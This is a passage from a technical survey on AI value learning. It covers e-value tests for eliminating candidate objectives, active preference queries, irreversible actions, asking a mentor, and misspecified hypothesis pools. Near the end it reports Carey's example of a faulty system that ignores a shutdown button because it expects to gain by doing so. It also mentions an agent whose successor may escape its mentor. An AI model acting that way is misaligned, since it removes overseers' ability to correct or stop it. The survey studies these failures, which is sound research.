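One solution is the universal portfolio, which the information theorist Thomas Cover introduced for investors. It divides the starting dollar among all possible fractions and lets each share grow separately. In the version that Waudby-Smith and colleagues describe, the logarithm of the total after n bets is at most ½ ln(n + 1) + ln 2 below that of the best fixed fraction. In the example, this raises the number of questions from about 3.6 to about 5.6 at the 5% level, and from about 16.6 to about 19.3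 at one in a million. As α shrinks, the number of extra questions grows so slowly that it becomes negligible relative to the total.

Elimination can take more questions when the truth is very close to the hypothesis under test. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, with α fixed, every test needs at least on the order of (1/I) × ln ln(1/I) questions along some sequence of ever closer alternatives, where I is the information per question. *Log-optimal two-sample testing by betting* (Ramdas, 2026) gives a test of whether two data sources differ, whose e-value grows at the best possible rate without a model of either source. But with its e-value threshold, the test has almost no chance of detecting differences that shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. A good fixed-size test can detect them.

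### Chernoff's rule for choosing questions

An assistant can also save questions by avoiding those on which the candidates agree. Herman Chernoff proposed a rule for this in 1959. Mukherjee, Tripathy and Nowak (2022), in *Chernoff Sampling for Active Testing and Extension to Active Regression*, set it out as an algorithm:

1. Find the candidate that best fits the answers so far.
2. For every available question, calculate how much information it would give against each rival if this leader were correct.
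3. Find the mix of questions that gives the most information against the rival that is hardest to rule out.
4. Draw a question at random from this mix, ask it and update the scores.
5. Stop when the leader is far enough ahead of every rival.

In symbols, step 3 chooses probabilities p(x) for the questions x to maximize

min over rivals r of Σ p(x) × KL(leader's answers to x ‖ r's answers to x).

Suppose the leader has two rivals, B and C. One question separates it only from B and another only from C, each giving 0.83 units of information. A third question separates it from both, giving 0.3 units against each. Asking the first two equally often gives an average of 0.42 units per question against each rival, so the rule never selects the third. If the third question gave 0.5 units against each, the rule would select only that question.

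The number of questions needed can depend more on which questions are available than on the elimination rule. If one question separated the correct candidate from all 99 rivals, ten questions would be enough on average, but if each question separated it from only one rival, the assistant would need ten per rival, or 990.

Chernoff proved that the ratio of the rule's expected loss to the lowest possible approaches 1 as the penalty for a wrong answer grows. But we learn little from this about the early questions, when the leader is often wrong. The rule then picks questions that test the wrong leader and may barely separate the correct hypothesis from the others. Mukherjee and colleagues bound the number of questions in this early phase separately. In one example with three hypotheses and a 10% error rate, the main early-phase term of their bound is about 300,000, while the term for confirming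 the right answer is 3.4.

Chernoff's proof also assumes that every question separates every pair of hypotheses, which is rarely true of questions about preferences. Naghshvar and Javidi (2013), in *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, remove this assumption with a first phase that can distinguish all pairs. Their method switches to Chernoff's rule only when one hypothesis is probable enough. They also criticize Chernoff's notion of optimality because it doesn't account for growth in the number of hypotheses.

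### What stopping and choosing each save

An earlier paper, *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing* (Naghshvar and Javidi, 2012), studies how to minimize the expected number of questions plus L times the probability of a wrong answer. For large L, this total grows in proportion to log L for every good method, so the methods differ only in the multiplier.

Using the answers so far to decide when to stop always lowers the multiplier by at least half. Also using them to choose each question lowers it further, unless a single mix of questions is best whichever hypothesis is true. In an example with two hypotheses and two noisy measurements, Naghshvar and Javidi's bounds imply that the first change cuts the multiplier by about 61%, and the second then cuts the remainder by 24%.

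Choosing questions adaptively can greatly reduce the number needed when there are 100 candidates, because the best questions depend on which candidate is correct. It would save no questions with just two candidates from the running example, because every question that separates them gives 0.83 units of information whichever one is correct.

If the assistant uses e-processes, how it chooses questions doesn't affect the risk of wrong elimination. It can therefore use Chernoff's rule to choose questions and the threshold of 1/α to decide which candidates to eliminate.

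### Removing volume from reward space

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) tested question choice with real people in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. Their robot shows a person two trajectories, such as two ways for a car to drive past another, and asks which is better. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and the candidates are all the possible lists of weights. After each answer, the robot multiplies every candidate's score by the probability of that answer under that candidate. The drop in the total score is the volume removed, and the robot designs each question to remove as much as possible.

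Suppose each of the hundred candidates starts with a score of 1. If a question splits them evenly, either answer leaves a total of 50 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.2 = 50, so it removes half the volume. If 90 candidates predict one answer and the person gives it, 90 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 74 remains, so the question removes only 26%. The method therefore favours questions that split the candidates evenly.

In a driving simulation, this method learned the reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't construct new ones. But each question takes a long time to construct, so Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, construct ten at a time. Their best method starts with the 200 most promising questions from a sample of 500,000. It repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and discards the less informative one until ten remain. Across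 five simulated tasks, this reduced the average time per question from 79–189 seconds to 4–6 seconds.

Asking questions in batches is somewhat less efficient, because the robot can't use the first answer to choose the second question. In the one task where the simulated person made mistakes, the original method needed the fewest questions, and the batch methods still did better than random questions. Ten volunteers answered 150 questions per task for two tasks, driving and tossing a ball into baskets. About 70 answers were enough to produce sensible driving, and about 100 for tossing.

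Two of the ten people had unusual driving preferences. One preferred a collision to leaving the road, and the other saw some collisions as near misses that were acceptable to keep up speed. The robot remained less certain about their weights than about the others'.

With batches of b questions, the method is theoretically guaranteed to remove at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best possible strategy, after asking b × ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For b = 10 and ε = 5%, that is about 30 times as many. The guarantee does not limit how far the correct candidate's score can fall. The experiments don't measure this either; they report how closely the direction of the average learned weights matches that of the true weights.

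A designer could add such a limit by dropping candidates only when their e-process reaches 1/α, but this requires the scores to be real probabilities. To save time, Bıyık and Sadigh replace the probability of an answer with min(1, e^g), where g is the reward of the chosen option minus that of the other. In the running example, the correct candidate scores 1 for each expected answer and 1/4 for each slip, while a candidate that is indifferent between all options always scores 1. Three slips take 15 questions on average and put the indifferent candidate ahead by 64 to 1. The shortcut can still find the right direction for the weights, but treating its scores as likelihoods and applying a threshold of 20 would eventually eliminate the correct candidate.

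### Questions that people can answer

Volume removal is also a flawed way to choose questions. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues prove in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) that showing the person two identical trajectories removes as much volume as any question can. Every candidate gives each answer a probability of one half, so half the volume disappears but the robot learns nothing. In practice the optimization usually finds a better question, but often a hard one, such as whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

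They instead choose the question with the highest information gain, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own average uncertainty when answering. The table compares the two measures for the hundred candidates, all with equal weight:

| Question | Least volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Splits the pool evenly, person answers correctly 80% of the time | 50% | 0.28 bits |
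| Splits the pool evenly, person answers correctly 95% of the time | 50% | 0.71 bits |
| Offers two identical options | 50% | 0 |
| All candidates predict the same answer with probability 80% | 20% | 0 |

In simulations of four tasks with 100 artificial users, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal in every task. Bıyık and colleagues then recruited 15 people for two simulated tasks and 12 for a task with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions.

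Bıyık and colleagues add a stopping rule. The robot subtracts a penalty from each question's information gain and stops when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. This can leave an improbable candidate untested. Suppose the leading candidate has 90% of the weight, B has 9.9% and C has 0.1%. One question separates the leader from B and gains 0.10 bits, and another separates the leader from C and gains 0.0012 bits. If each question's penalty is 0.01 bits, the robot asks about B for a while and then stops without asking about C. Chernoff's rule would ask about both equally often, because it ignores how improbable a rival is. A guardrail that follows the most cautious surviving theory may be unable to allow any action until C is settled.

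Information gain remains a standard objective for choosing questions. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) describes CRED, a system that also varies the robot's setting so that the options differ more. With ten simulated users, CRED came close to the true rewards within 15 rounds, faster than the methods it was compared with. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot directs the person's attention to particular features and assumes that these features influence the answer most. It then picks the question with the highest information gain under that assumption.

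*Improving through Interaction* (2026) identifies a drawback of showing people the most informative options late in learning. These are the options that the robot's current best estimate rates equally, and they can all be poor, so a person may see no improvement even though the robot has nearly learned what they want. The proposed method, CMA-ES-IG, aims to show informative options that also get visibly better over time.

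*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) extends active questioning to neural networks, which have too many parameters to compute an exact posterior. Its algorithm first trains a network on a small set of answers and records how the parameters change. It then restricts the search to the few directions that account for most of that change, and updates a bell-shaped distribution over them after each new answer. This makes the calculation manageable, but it also excludes all reward functions outside those directions before testing whether the evidence counts against them.

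## Mistakes that cannot be undone

A wrong elimination can become permanent because the assistant never reconsiders the candidate, or because it takes an irreversible action based on the error. Changing the elimination rule can solve the first problem, but the second also depends on when the assistant acts.

### Letting candidates return

As long as the assumptions behind a confidence sequence hold, keeping a rejected candidate out permanently does not raise the error rate, because the guarantee already covers every set in the sequence. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) credits this observation to Darling and Robbins (1967).

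If the correct candidate drops out, readmission shortens the time it is missing. In the running example with a known rival, that time averages only 2.2 questions in total if the assistant keeps asking questions that separate the correct candidate from the rival. An assistant that asks only about differences among the remaining candidates may never ask a question that lets the correct one return.

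Permanent elimination also makes the order of the answers matter. Three slips followed by 17 expected answers eliminate the correct candidate, while the same answers in reverse order do not. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) reports that Jennison and Turnbull argued against this kind of dependence in 1989, on the grounds that an estimate should depend only on a sufficient summary of the data so far. In this example, that summary is the count of answers on each side.

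The stronger reason to allow readmission is that people's objectives can change. Suppose a person follows objective A for ten questions and then switches to B, and every question distinguishes the two. By the switch, A leads by six answers on average, and the assistant has probably eliminated B. If the assistant can readmit hypotheses, B returns about seven questions after the switch. If elimination is permanent, the assistant also eliminates A about 15 questions after the switch and has no hypotheses left.

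An empty set is at least a warning that the assumptions may have failed. While they hold, the set becomes empty with probability at most α, because the correct candidate must have been ruled out. Some analysts respond by discarding all the data and starting again. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* objects that this takes them from a precise estimate to almost no knowledge in a single step, and that the estimates just before the reset may be misleading. It recommends sets that can readmit ruled-out candidates when the true value can drift.

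An assistant could also keep a posterior weight for every candidate instead of deleting any. Under Bayes' rule, a candidate's weight can recover unless it is zero. If the odds on the correct candidate have fallen to one in a million against a single rival, it needs ten more answers in its favor than against it to reach even odds. That takes an average of about 17 questions that separate the two.

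For the same reason, Ramdas and Wang suggest averaging each new experiment's e-value with 1 before multiplying it by the e-values from earlier experiments, so that no single experiment can reduce the accumulated evidence by more than half.

Keeping a tiny weight on the correct hypothesis lets the assistant still learn that it is correct, but has little effect on the next decision if the assistant averages over the hypotheses. The assistant may still take an action that is disastrous under the correct hypothesis. If that action is irreversible, increasing the weight later won't undo the harm.

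### Setting the level by the stakes

AI agents can already take actions that cannot be undone. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) lists deleting records, submitting forms, sending messages and making financial transactions, and points out that an early irreversible step can limit which corrections are possible later.

Suppose that eliminating the correct candidate costs L and each question costs c. Adding the two costs together, as Naghshvar and Javidi do, gives a formula for the best α. A test at level α has an expected loss of at most αL. It takes about ln(1/α)/I questions to eliminate a wrong candidate, where I is the information per question. The total cost is therefore about

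αL + c × ln(1/α)/I.

Raising α changes this total at the rate L − c/(αI), which is zero when

α = c/(L × I).

With L = 1,000,000, c = 1 and I = 0.83, the best level is about 0.0000012, and elimination takes about 16 informative questions. The lead can only be a whole number of answers, so the best practical rule is to eliminate at a lead of ten, which takes about 17 questions. Raising the stakes a thousandfold adds only about eight questions, because ln(1,000)/0.83 is about 8.3.

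At the best level, the expected loss αL equals c/I, whatever the size of L. In the example, this equals the loss from asking 1.2 questions. The assistant should therefore keep asking until the remaining expected loss is about as large as the loss from asking another question.

A designer who is unsure of L should guess high. Setting α a thousand times too low raises the total cost from about 18 to 25, while setting it a thousand times too high raises the total to about 1,200, nearly all of it expected loss.

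In a pool of 100 where the correct rival is unknown, the assistant needs about 5.5 more questions if every question separates the candidates, but the best α stays the same. Naghshvar and Javidi's *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing* relates a large penalty L to an error limit of 1/(L log L). For a penalty of a million, this limit is around 20 times stricter than the one given by the formula above, but it adds only three or four questions.

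### What the formula leaves out

Many questions may not distinguish between the two candidates. If only one in ten does, I falls to 0.083 and elimination takes about 136 questions. As I approaches zero, the recommended α rises to 1, which would mean dropping a candidate with no evidence against it. The formula fails here because it assumes the assistant must eliminate one of the two. The assistant could instead keep both and look for an action acceptable under either.

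The formula also covers only one learner. If 1,000 independent assistants each use a level of 5%, up to 50 of them on average will rule out the correct candidate. To keep that average at 0.05, each assistant needs a level of 0.005%, which raises the required lead from three answers to eight and the average number of questions from 5 to 13.

If the assistants are copies that make the same errors, the average number of failures is still at most 50, but all 1,000 may fail together 5% of the time. Failing together could do much more damage than 1,000 separate failures, and if it does, L is too low.

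If the possible loss has no finite bound, the formula sets α to zero and the assistant never stops asking. The formula also requires the designer to know L before the first question, but people often learn what is at stake only after they have seen the evidence.

### When the stakes become known later

An ordinary test requires the analyst to choose α before seeing the data. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (Chugg, Lardy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an epidemiologist who waits for the p-value and then rejects the null hypothesis at whatever level it reaches. If she would do this for any p-value up to 10%, her true error rate is 10%, even when she reports 1%.

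In *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, Grünwald (2024) solves this problem by limiting the expected loss instead of the probability of an error. In one example, officials can vaccinate everyone over 60, everyone over 40 or the whole population. If the vaccine is ineffective, these actions lead to losses of 20, 100 and 500, and the officials want the expected loss to be at most 1.

With p-values, the obvious rule is to choose the most drastic action for which the p-value times the loss is at most 1. The three actions then require p-values of at most 5%, 1% and 0.2%. If the vaccine is ineffective, every p-value is equally likely, so the expected loss is

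(0.05 − 0.01) × 20 + (0.01 − 0.002) × 100 + 0.002 × 500 = 2.6.

This is well over the limit. A fourth action with a loss of 2,500 would raise it to 3.4, and Grünwald shows that with more actions it can grow without bound. The problem also arises when officials have only one action to consider at a time, if strong evidence leads someone to propose a more drastic one.

The e-value rule allows an action only if its loss is at most the e-value times the limit. If the vaccine is ineffective, the e-value averages at most 1, so the expected loss stays within the limit no matter who chose the options or when. Grünwald also proves that any rule with this guarantee is based on an e-value if it cannot be improved.

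The idea came out of research on false discovery rates. *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference* (2026) traces it to Katsevich and Ramdas, and cites Koning's proof that any p-value that remains valid at significance levels chosen after seeing the data is the reciprocal of an e-value.

For a value learner, the null hypothesis is that a candidate is correct, and the loss is the harm an action would do if the candidate is correct. Suppose the candidate is "this person wants to keep their old photographs". A rival leads it by four answers, so the e-value against it is 4⁴, or 256. The assistant has been asked to free up storage, and the limit on expected harm is 1.

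| Action | Harm if the person wants the photographs | Lead needed | Allowed now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress the photographs slightly | 20 | 3 | Yes |
| Move them to a bin that empties in 30 days | 200 | 4 | Yes |
| Erase them and all backups | 10,000 | 7 | No |

On this evidence, the assistant may move the photographs to the bin but may not erase them. If the rival is correct, five more separating questions will be enough on average to allow erasure. An ordinary 5% test converts into an e-value of either 20 or zero, so it could never justify more than moving the photographs to the bin, however one-sided the answers.

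Grünwald extends the rule to a collection of hypotheses, which suggests a way to act without deleting any candidates. The assistant takes an action only if, for every candidate, the harm under that candidate is at most its e-value times the limit. The correct candidate's e-value is at most 1 on average, so the expected harm under that candidate is at most the limit. This bound needs no correction for the number of candidates.

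The rule can be very restrictive. As the evidence for the correct candidate grows, its e-value tends towards zero, and so does the harm that the rule permits under that candidate. The assistant therefore needs a fallback that is harmless under every candidate. The limit applies to each decision separately, so ten decisions could bring the total expected harm to ten times the limit.

The guarantee is an average over all the situations that might have arisen. When the assistant erases photographs at an e-value of 10,000, it may therefore be wrong more often than once in 10,000 such cases. Bayesian decisions adapt to new stakes automatically, but as Chugg, Lardy and colleagues note, they give no error guarantee without a prior.

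E-values allow the error level to be chosen after seeing the data, but this flexibility requires more data. For the mean of a normal distribution, Grünwald calculates that a 95% confidence interval based on e-values is about 1.4 times as wide as the standard one, so it needs about twice as many observations to reach the same width. When many hypotheses may be true, Hartog and Lei prove that closed testing with e-values gives a similar guarantee for familywise errors at levels chosen after the data.

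### Asking a mentor before acting

All these rules need a number for the harm an action would do. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do and tries to keep the total probability of catastrophe low. The paper counts any irreparable harm as a catastrophe, including a serious medical error or a car crash.

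At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

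The agent's regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe over all steps minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want regret to approach zero as the number of steps grows. An agent with a 1% risk at each of 10,000 steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, so a low average risk is not enough. They also want the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help to approach zero.

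The agent can learn from similar situations. If it copies what the mentor did in another situation, the added risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization.

Even so, they prove that success is impossible in general. If the agent asks on a vanishing share of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1, so it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof works as follows:

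1. Represent each situation by a random number between 0 and 1, and divide that range into many equal sections.
2. In each section, make one of two actions perfectly safe and the other slightly risky. Choose the safe one independently for each section.
3. Use many more sections than the agent has questions, so that it never asks in most of them and has to guess.
4. Use many fewer sections than there are steps, so that the small risks from wrong guesses add up.

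With a million steps, 1,000 questions and 10,000 sections, at least 90% of the sections get no question. The agent guesses wrongly about 450,000 times. If the constant in local generalization is 1, each wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

The agent can succeed if it knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn in the standard theory, where no mistake is catastrophic. It is enough for the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, which measures how hard the class is to learn when an adversary picks the situations. A finite VC dimension, a weaker measure of complexity, is also enough if the situations are not too concentrated in a small region.

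The algorithm in the 2024 paper keeps a weight for each policy in a finite approximation of the class. At occasional random steps, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of policies that predicted the wrong action. On other steps, it draws a policy according to the weights, which limit the number of mistakes. Before taking that policy's action, it checks whether the mentor has shown the same action in a similar enough situation, and asks the mentor if not. This check limits the risk from each mistake.

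No policy's weight reaches zero, so a policy that starts badly can recover. This agent needs no prior over models of the mentor, unlike the imitator that asks for help when its retained models disagree.

The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complex. If a situation has n numerical features and the agent takes T steps, the regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks as T^(−1/(4n+2)). If we ignore constants and logarithms, the agent asks on about 10% of a million steps when situations have one feature, and on about 72% when they have ten.

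### Earning reward without a second chance

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve nothing else. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also seek reward in an environment that never resets and where actions have permanent effects.

A choice between two unexplored actions illustrates the difficulty. One leads to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"). An agent with no help or prior knowledge can only guess which is which.

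To measure regret, they start the agent and the mentor in the same state, run them separately and compare the total rewards. Some earlier work compares the two only from states the agent has already reached. By that measure, an agent in Hell counts as successful, because the mentor could do no better from there.

Under similar assumptions about the policy class and local generalization, both the regret and the number of questions provably grow more slowly than the number of steps. Any algorithm that meets the standard for avoiding catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, without modification. This is because the agent never sees its payoffs, so it must behave safely for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. One such function can represent the chance of reaching the kinds of state that the mentor would reach.

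Total regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With ten features and a million steps, again leaving out constants, the agent asks on more than half the steps. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The algorithm must measure the similarity of situations perfectly, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. They suggest that initial demonstrations could greatly reduce the number of questions.

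*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes another agent with a mentor. The agent hands control to the mentor as soon as an event fits a simple description of catastrophe, and the mentor can then shut it down. If the harm is irreversible, the description has to cover an early stage of the harm. The agent is not computable, and it avoids some harmless actions because it can't distinguish good new events from bad ones. Its safety also depends on its mentors never causing the catastrophe themselves. If the agent has already built a successor, the mentor may be unable to stop it.

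### With nobody to ask

When no mentor is available, an agent may still have the option of doing nothing. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent with an existing policy that works well in familiar situations. At each step, the agent either follows the policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns zero, while following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy's reward can change only gradually as situations become less familiar.

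A single careless step can make expected regret infinite. This can happen to an agent that always follows the policy on the first step, if very unfamiliar situations are common enough that their average distance from familiar ones is infinite. Many standard algorithms begin with such careless steps, because they try every option once.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm follows the policy only within a trusted region around familiar situations and stops wherever the evidence already shows harm. The region is larger when the agent has more steps ahead. If situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the average regret per step approaches zero, although the bound grows exponentially with the number of features.

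Caution cannot help if every situation is far from any familiar one. The policy might be excellent or disastrous, and the agent can find out only by risking disaster. If it abstains, it stays safe but learns nothing about what the policy would have done.

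## When no candidate is correct or people are modelled wrongly

Every bound on wrong elimination so far assumes realizability, meaning that the pool contains a correct candidate and the response model is right, but either condition can fail.

### Noise and bias in the answers

Suppose the assistant believes that the person follows the correct candidate 80% of the time, but the true figure is p. If p is above one half, the chance that a single rival ever leads the correct candidate by k answers is [(1 − p)/p]ᵏ. Otherwise, the rival is certain to gain that lead eventually.

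| Answers that follow the correct candidate | Rival ever leads by 3 | By 6 | By 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (as assumed) | 1.6% | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 60% | 30% | 8.8% | 1.7% |
| 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Requiring a larger lead before ruling out a candidate can make up for extra noise. If 60% of answers favour the correct candidate, a required lead of eight lowers the risk of ruling it out to 3.9%, although eliminating a wrong candidate then takes 40 separating questions on average. If only 40% do, a larger required lead only delays the error. The correct candidate lasts about 15 questions on average when the required lead is three, and about 50 when it is ten.

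Answers that match what a person wants only 40% of the time suggest a systematic bias. Someone who wants to eat healthily might pick the sweeter dish 60% of the time. Their answers then look exactly like those of a person who wants sweet food and chooses wrongly 40% of the time, so more questions of this kind make the assistant more confident in the wrong objective.

A wrong slip rate does less harm to a learner that only needs a best guess. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove that a robot that infers a person's reward weights from their orders, and uses the weights that fit those orders best, takes the same actions whatever level of rationality it assumes. This is because a wrong level multiplies all the weights by the same factor. Similarly, the candidate that matches the most answers leads the pool under any assumed slip rate below 50%. But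 ruling out candidates also depends on the size of the lead, which a wrong slip rate exaggerates or understates.

### An objective missing from the pool

Suppose none of the hundred candidates is correct. The best of them, W, agrees with the person's true objective on 90% of questions, and the others agree with it on half. The person still answers wrongly one time in five, so their answers match W with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. A typical other candidate falls six answers behind W after about 25 questions, and W usually ends up as the only candidate left, with nearly all of the assistant's posterior weight. If the 10% of questions on which W is wrong all concern privacy, the assistant will then misjudge the person's wishes about privacy every time.

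*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) reports this kind of false confidence in simulations. The learner asked a designer which of several reward functions they preferred. When the true reward included interactions between features but the learner considered only weighted sums of features, its uncertainty became low, yet it performed badly in new environments.

In the study by Milli and colleagues, a robot with the right model never does worse on average than one that obeys every order, and it does better if the person sometimes gives poor orders. In simulations with ten features, a robot whose model lacked some of them disobeyed more often than it would have with the right model, and it could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still reached the highest possible advantage over blind obedience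 in the long run. Including too many features is therefore safer than including too few, at least in this setting.

Carey shows how a single programming error can have the same effect as a missing objective. A system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The person knows θ and recommends an action. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the system value the risky action at 2 + 52θ, so it takes that action whatever the person recommends. In half of these cases, or 5% overall, θ is 1 and the risky action loses 50, which brings the average result down to about −1.05.

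The faulty system is uncertain about θ, but the same action is best under both of its hypotheses, so it has no reason to defer. A shutdown button does not help, because the system expects to gain by ignoring it. If the designers hard-code obedience to the button, the person can earn 0.9 on average, unless the system finds a way to avoid situations where the button works. Earlier theorems that guaranteed deference assumed that the system's beliefs about θ were correct given its evidence, and the sign error violates that assumption.

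### Features that never came up

A pool can contain the right objective even when the evidence doesn't cover one of that objective's features. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), a designer writes a reward function for a robot that crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. The training maps contain no lava, so the designer doesn't think to penalize it. A robot that follows the reward function literally may drive through any lava it encounters.

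The proposed robot instead treats the written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants. It reasons as follows:

1. The designer chose a reward function that produces good behaviour on the training maps.
2. A reward function that penalizes lava would have produced the same behaviour there, so the evidence cannot rule it out.
3. The robot draws a sample of reward functions that fit the evidence, and chooses the route whose worst-case reward across the sample is highest.

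On test maps with 5% lava, this robot entered lava much less often than the literal one. It also did better when lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numerical measurements of each square. It still largely avoided lava if the designer's reward was a function of those measurements, but did worse if the reward depended on a classifier trained to recognize only dirt, grass and the target.

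This protection works only if the pool contains at least one reward function that penalizes lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot described terrain only by its colour values, a weighted sum of those values would be unlikely to represent the true reward well. The robot's caution also makes it avoid good things it has never seen, such as a giant pot of gold. Asking the designer would be better, but the method of Mindermann and colleagues cannot learn the weight of a feature absent from the training environment, because none of the designer's answers depend on it.

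### Allowing for an unknown error rate

One remedy is to give each candidate its own unknown slip rate. If the assistant allows any rate up to 50%, a person who is right only 60% of the time no longer raises the risk of wrong elimination above α. But answers that contradict a wrong candidate can now count as slips, so eliminating it takes more separating questions. With α = 5%, the minimum number rises from 3.6 to about 16.

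*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses the estimated error rate as a warning sign. In its example, a person keeps pushing a robot arm down so that it carries cups close to the table, but none of the robot's candidate objectives includes distance from the table. The pushes look random under every candidate, so the robot infers that none of them explains the pushes.

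This works when every candidate fits badly. But in the hundred-candidate example, W needs a slip rate of only 26% instead of 20%, which looks like slight carelessness. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a missing objective for slight noise, especially when its pool is flexible enough to explain most inputs. They think the solution is to collect more human input and make it more varied.

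Treating the slip rate as unknown doesn't help with bias either. If the person's answers agree with the correct candidate only 40% of the time, the assistant would have to allow slip rates above 50% to keep that candidate. But then a candidate that favours one answer with a 40% slip rate makes the same predictions as a rival that favours the opposite answer with a 60% slip rate, so no answer can distinguish them.

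Another remedy is to limit how much any one answer can count. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024) builds on a 1965 test by Peter Huber that puts an upper and a lower limit on each likelihood ratio. Suppose the assistant tolerates an error of 20 percentage points in every predicted probability. The correct candidate may then match as few as 60% of the answers, and a wrong rival as many as 40%. The assistant multiplies the ratio by 60/40 = 1.5 for each answer that favours the rival, instead of by 4, so reaching a ratio of 20 requires a lead of eight answers. If the person's answers match the correct candidate 80% of the time, eliminating a wrong candidate takes about 13 separating questions instead of five.

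The guarantee holds even if the errors depend on earlier answers, as they might when a person gets tired. But the tolerance must be less than half the distance between the two candidates' predictions. That distance is 60 percentage points here, so the tolerance must be below 30 points. A bias that lowers agreement from 80% to 40% shifts it by 40 points, which exceeds that limit.

### A reserve candidate and the empty set

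The assistant could also add a candidate that stands for "none of these". Without one, it may never find out that the whole pool is wrong. If it bets against each candidate on a fixed average of the others, the best-fitting candidate always has an e-value of at most 1, because an average of likelihoods can't exceed the largest, so that candidate stays in the current set however badly it fits. The set can become empty only if the assistant makes eliminations permanent and the best-fitting candidate changes over time.

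The simplest reserve candidate gives every answer a probability of one half. Against a candidate that expects 80% agreement, each match multiplies the reserve's likelihood ratio by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each mismatch multiplies it by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The reserve therefore gains on any candidate that matches less than about 66% of the answers. If the assistant gives the reserve half the weight in every bet, the reserve's ratio must reach 40 to rule out a candidate, which takes about 44 questions when that candidate matches 60% of the answers. The other 99 rivals share the remaining half, and each still needs a lead of six.

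This reserve would never detect that W is wrong, since W matches 74% of the answers. A bet that the match rate is exactly 74% would need about 285 questions to reject W at the 5% level. The assistant needs fewer questions if it suspects where W is wrong. The answers match W on only 20% of privacy questions, so a bet on the opposite of W's predictions for those questions needs about five of them, or 50 questions in all. If the assistant doesn't know which topic to suspect and spreads its stake over 100 topics, it needs about 100 questions.

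*Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) constructs a test of one hypothesis, with a tolerance, against everything else. The test estimates the alternative from the data. If the hypothesis is false by more than the tolerance, the test is sure to reject it eventually, and for small α it does so about as fast as a test designed for the true distribution. With a tolerance of 5 points, the null hypothesis would be that W's match rate is between 75% and 85%. Rejecting it would take at least about 55 questions if the true rate were 60%, and estimating the alternative could raise that to about 150. If the true rate were 74%, the minimum would be about 11,000, because 74% is just outside the tolerated range.

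An empty set is strong evidence that an assumption has failed, because the set is unlikely to be empty when all the assumptions hold. It doesn't show which assumption failed. For example, if the correct candidate is in the pool but the person follows it only 60% of the time, the coin-flipping reserve will eliminate it along with all the others.

A single surviving candidate is much weaker evidence that the assumptions hold, because its errors may have gone undetected by the bets and questions. Carey gives an extreme case in which a system treats a good action and a bad one as the same. It observes the person repeatedly choosing the good one, and its predictions appear perfect, but when it takes over, it performs the bad one every time.

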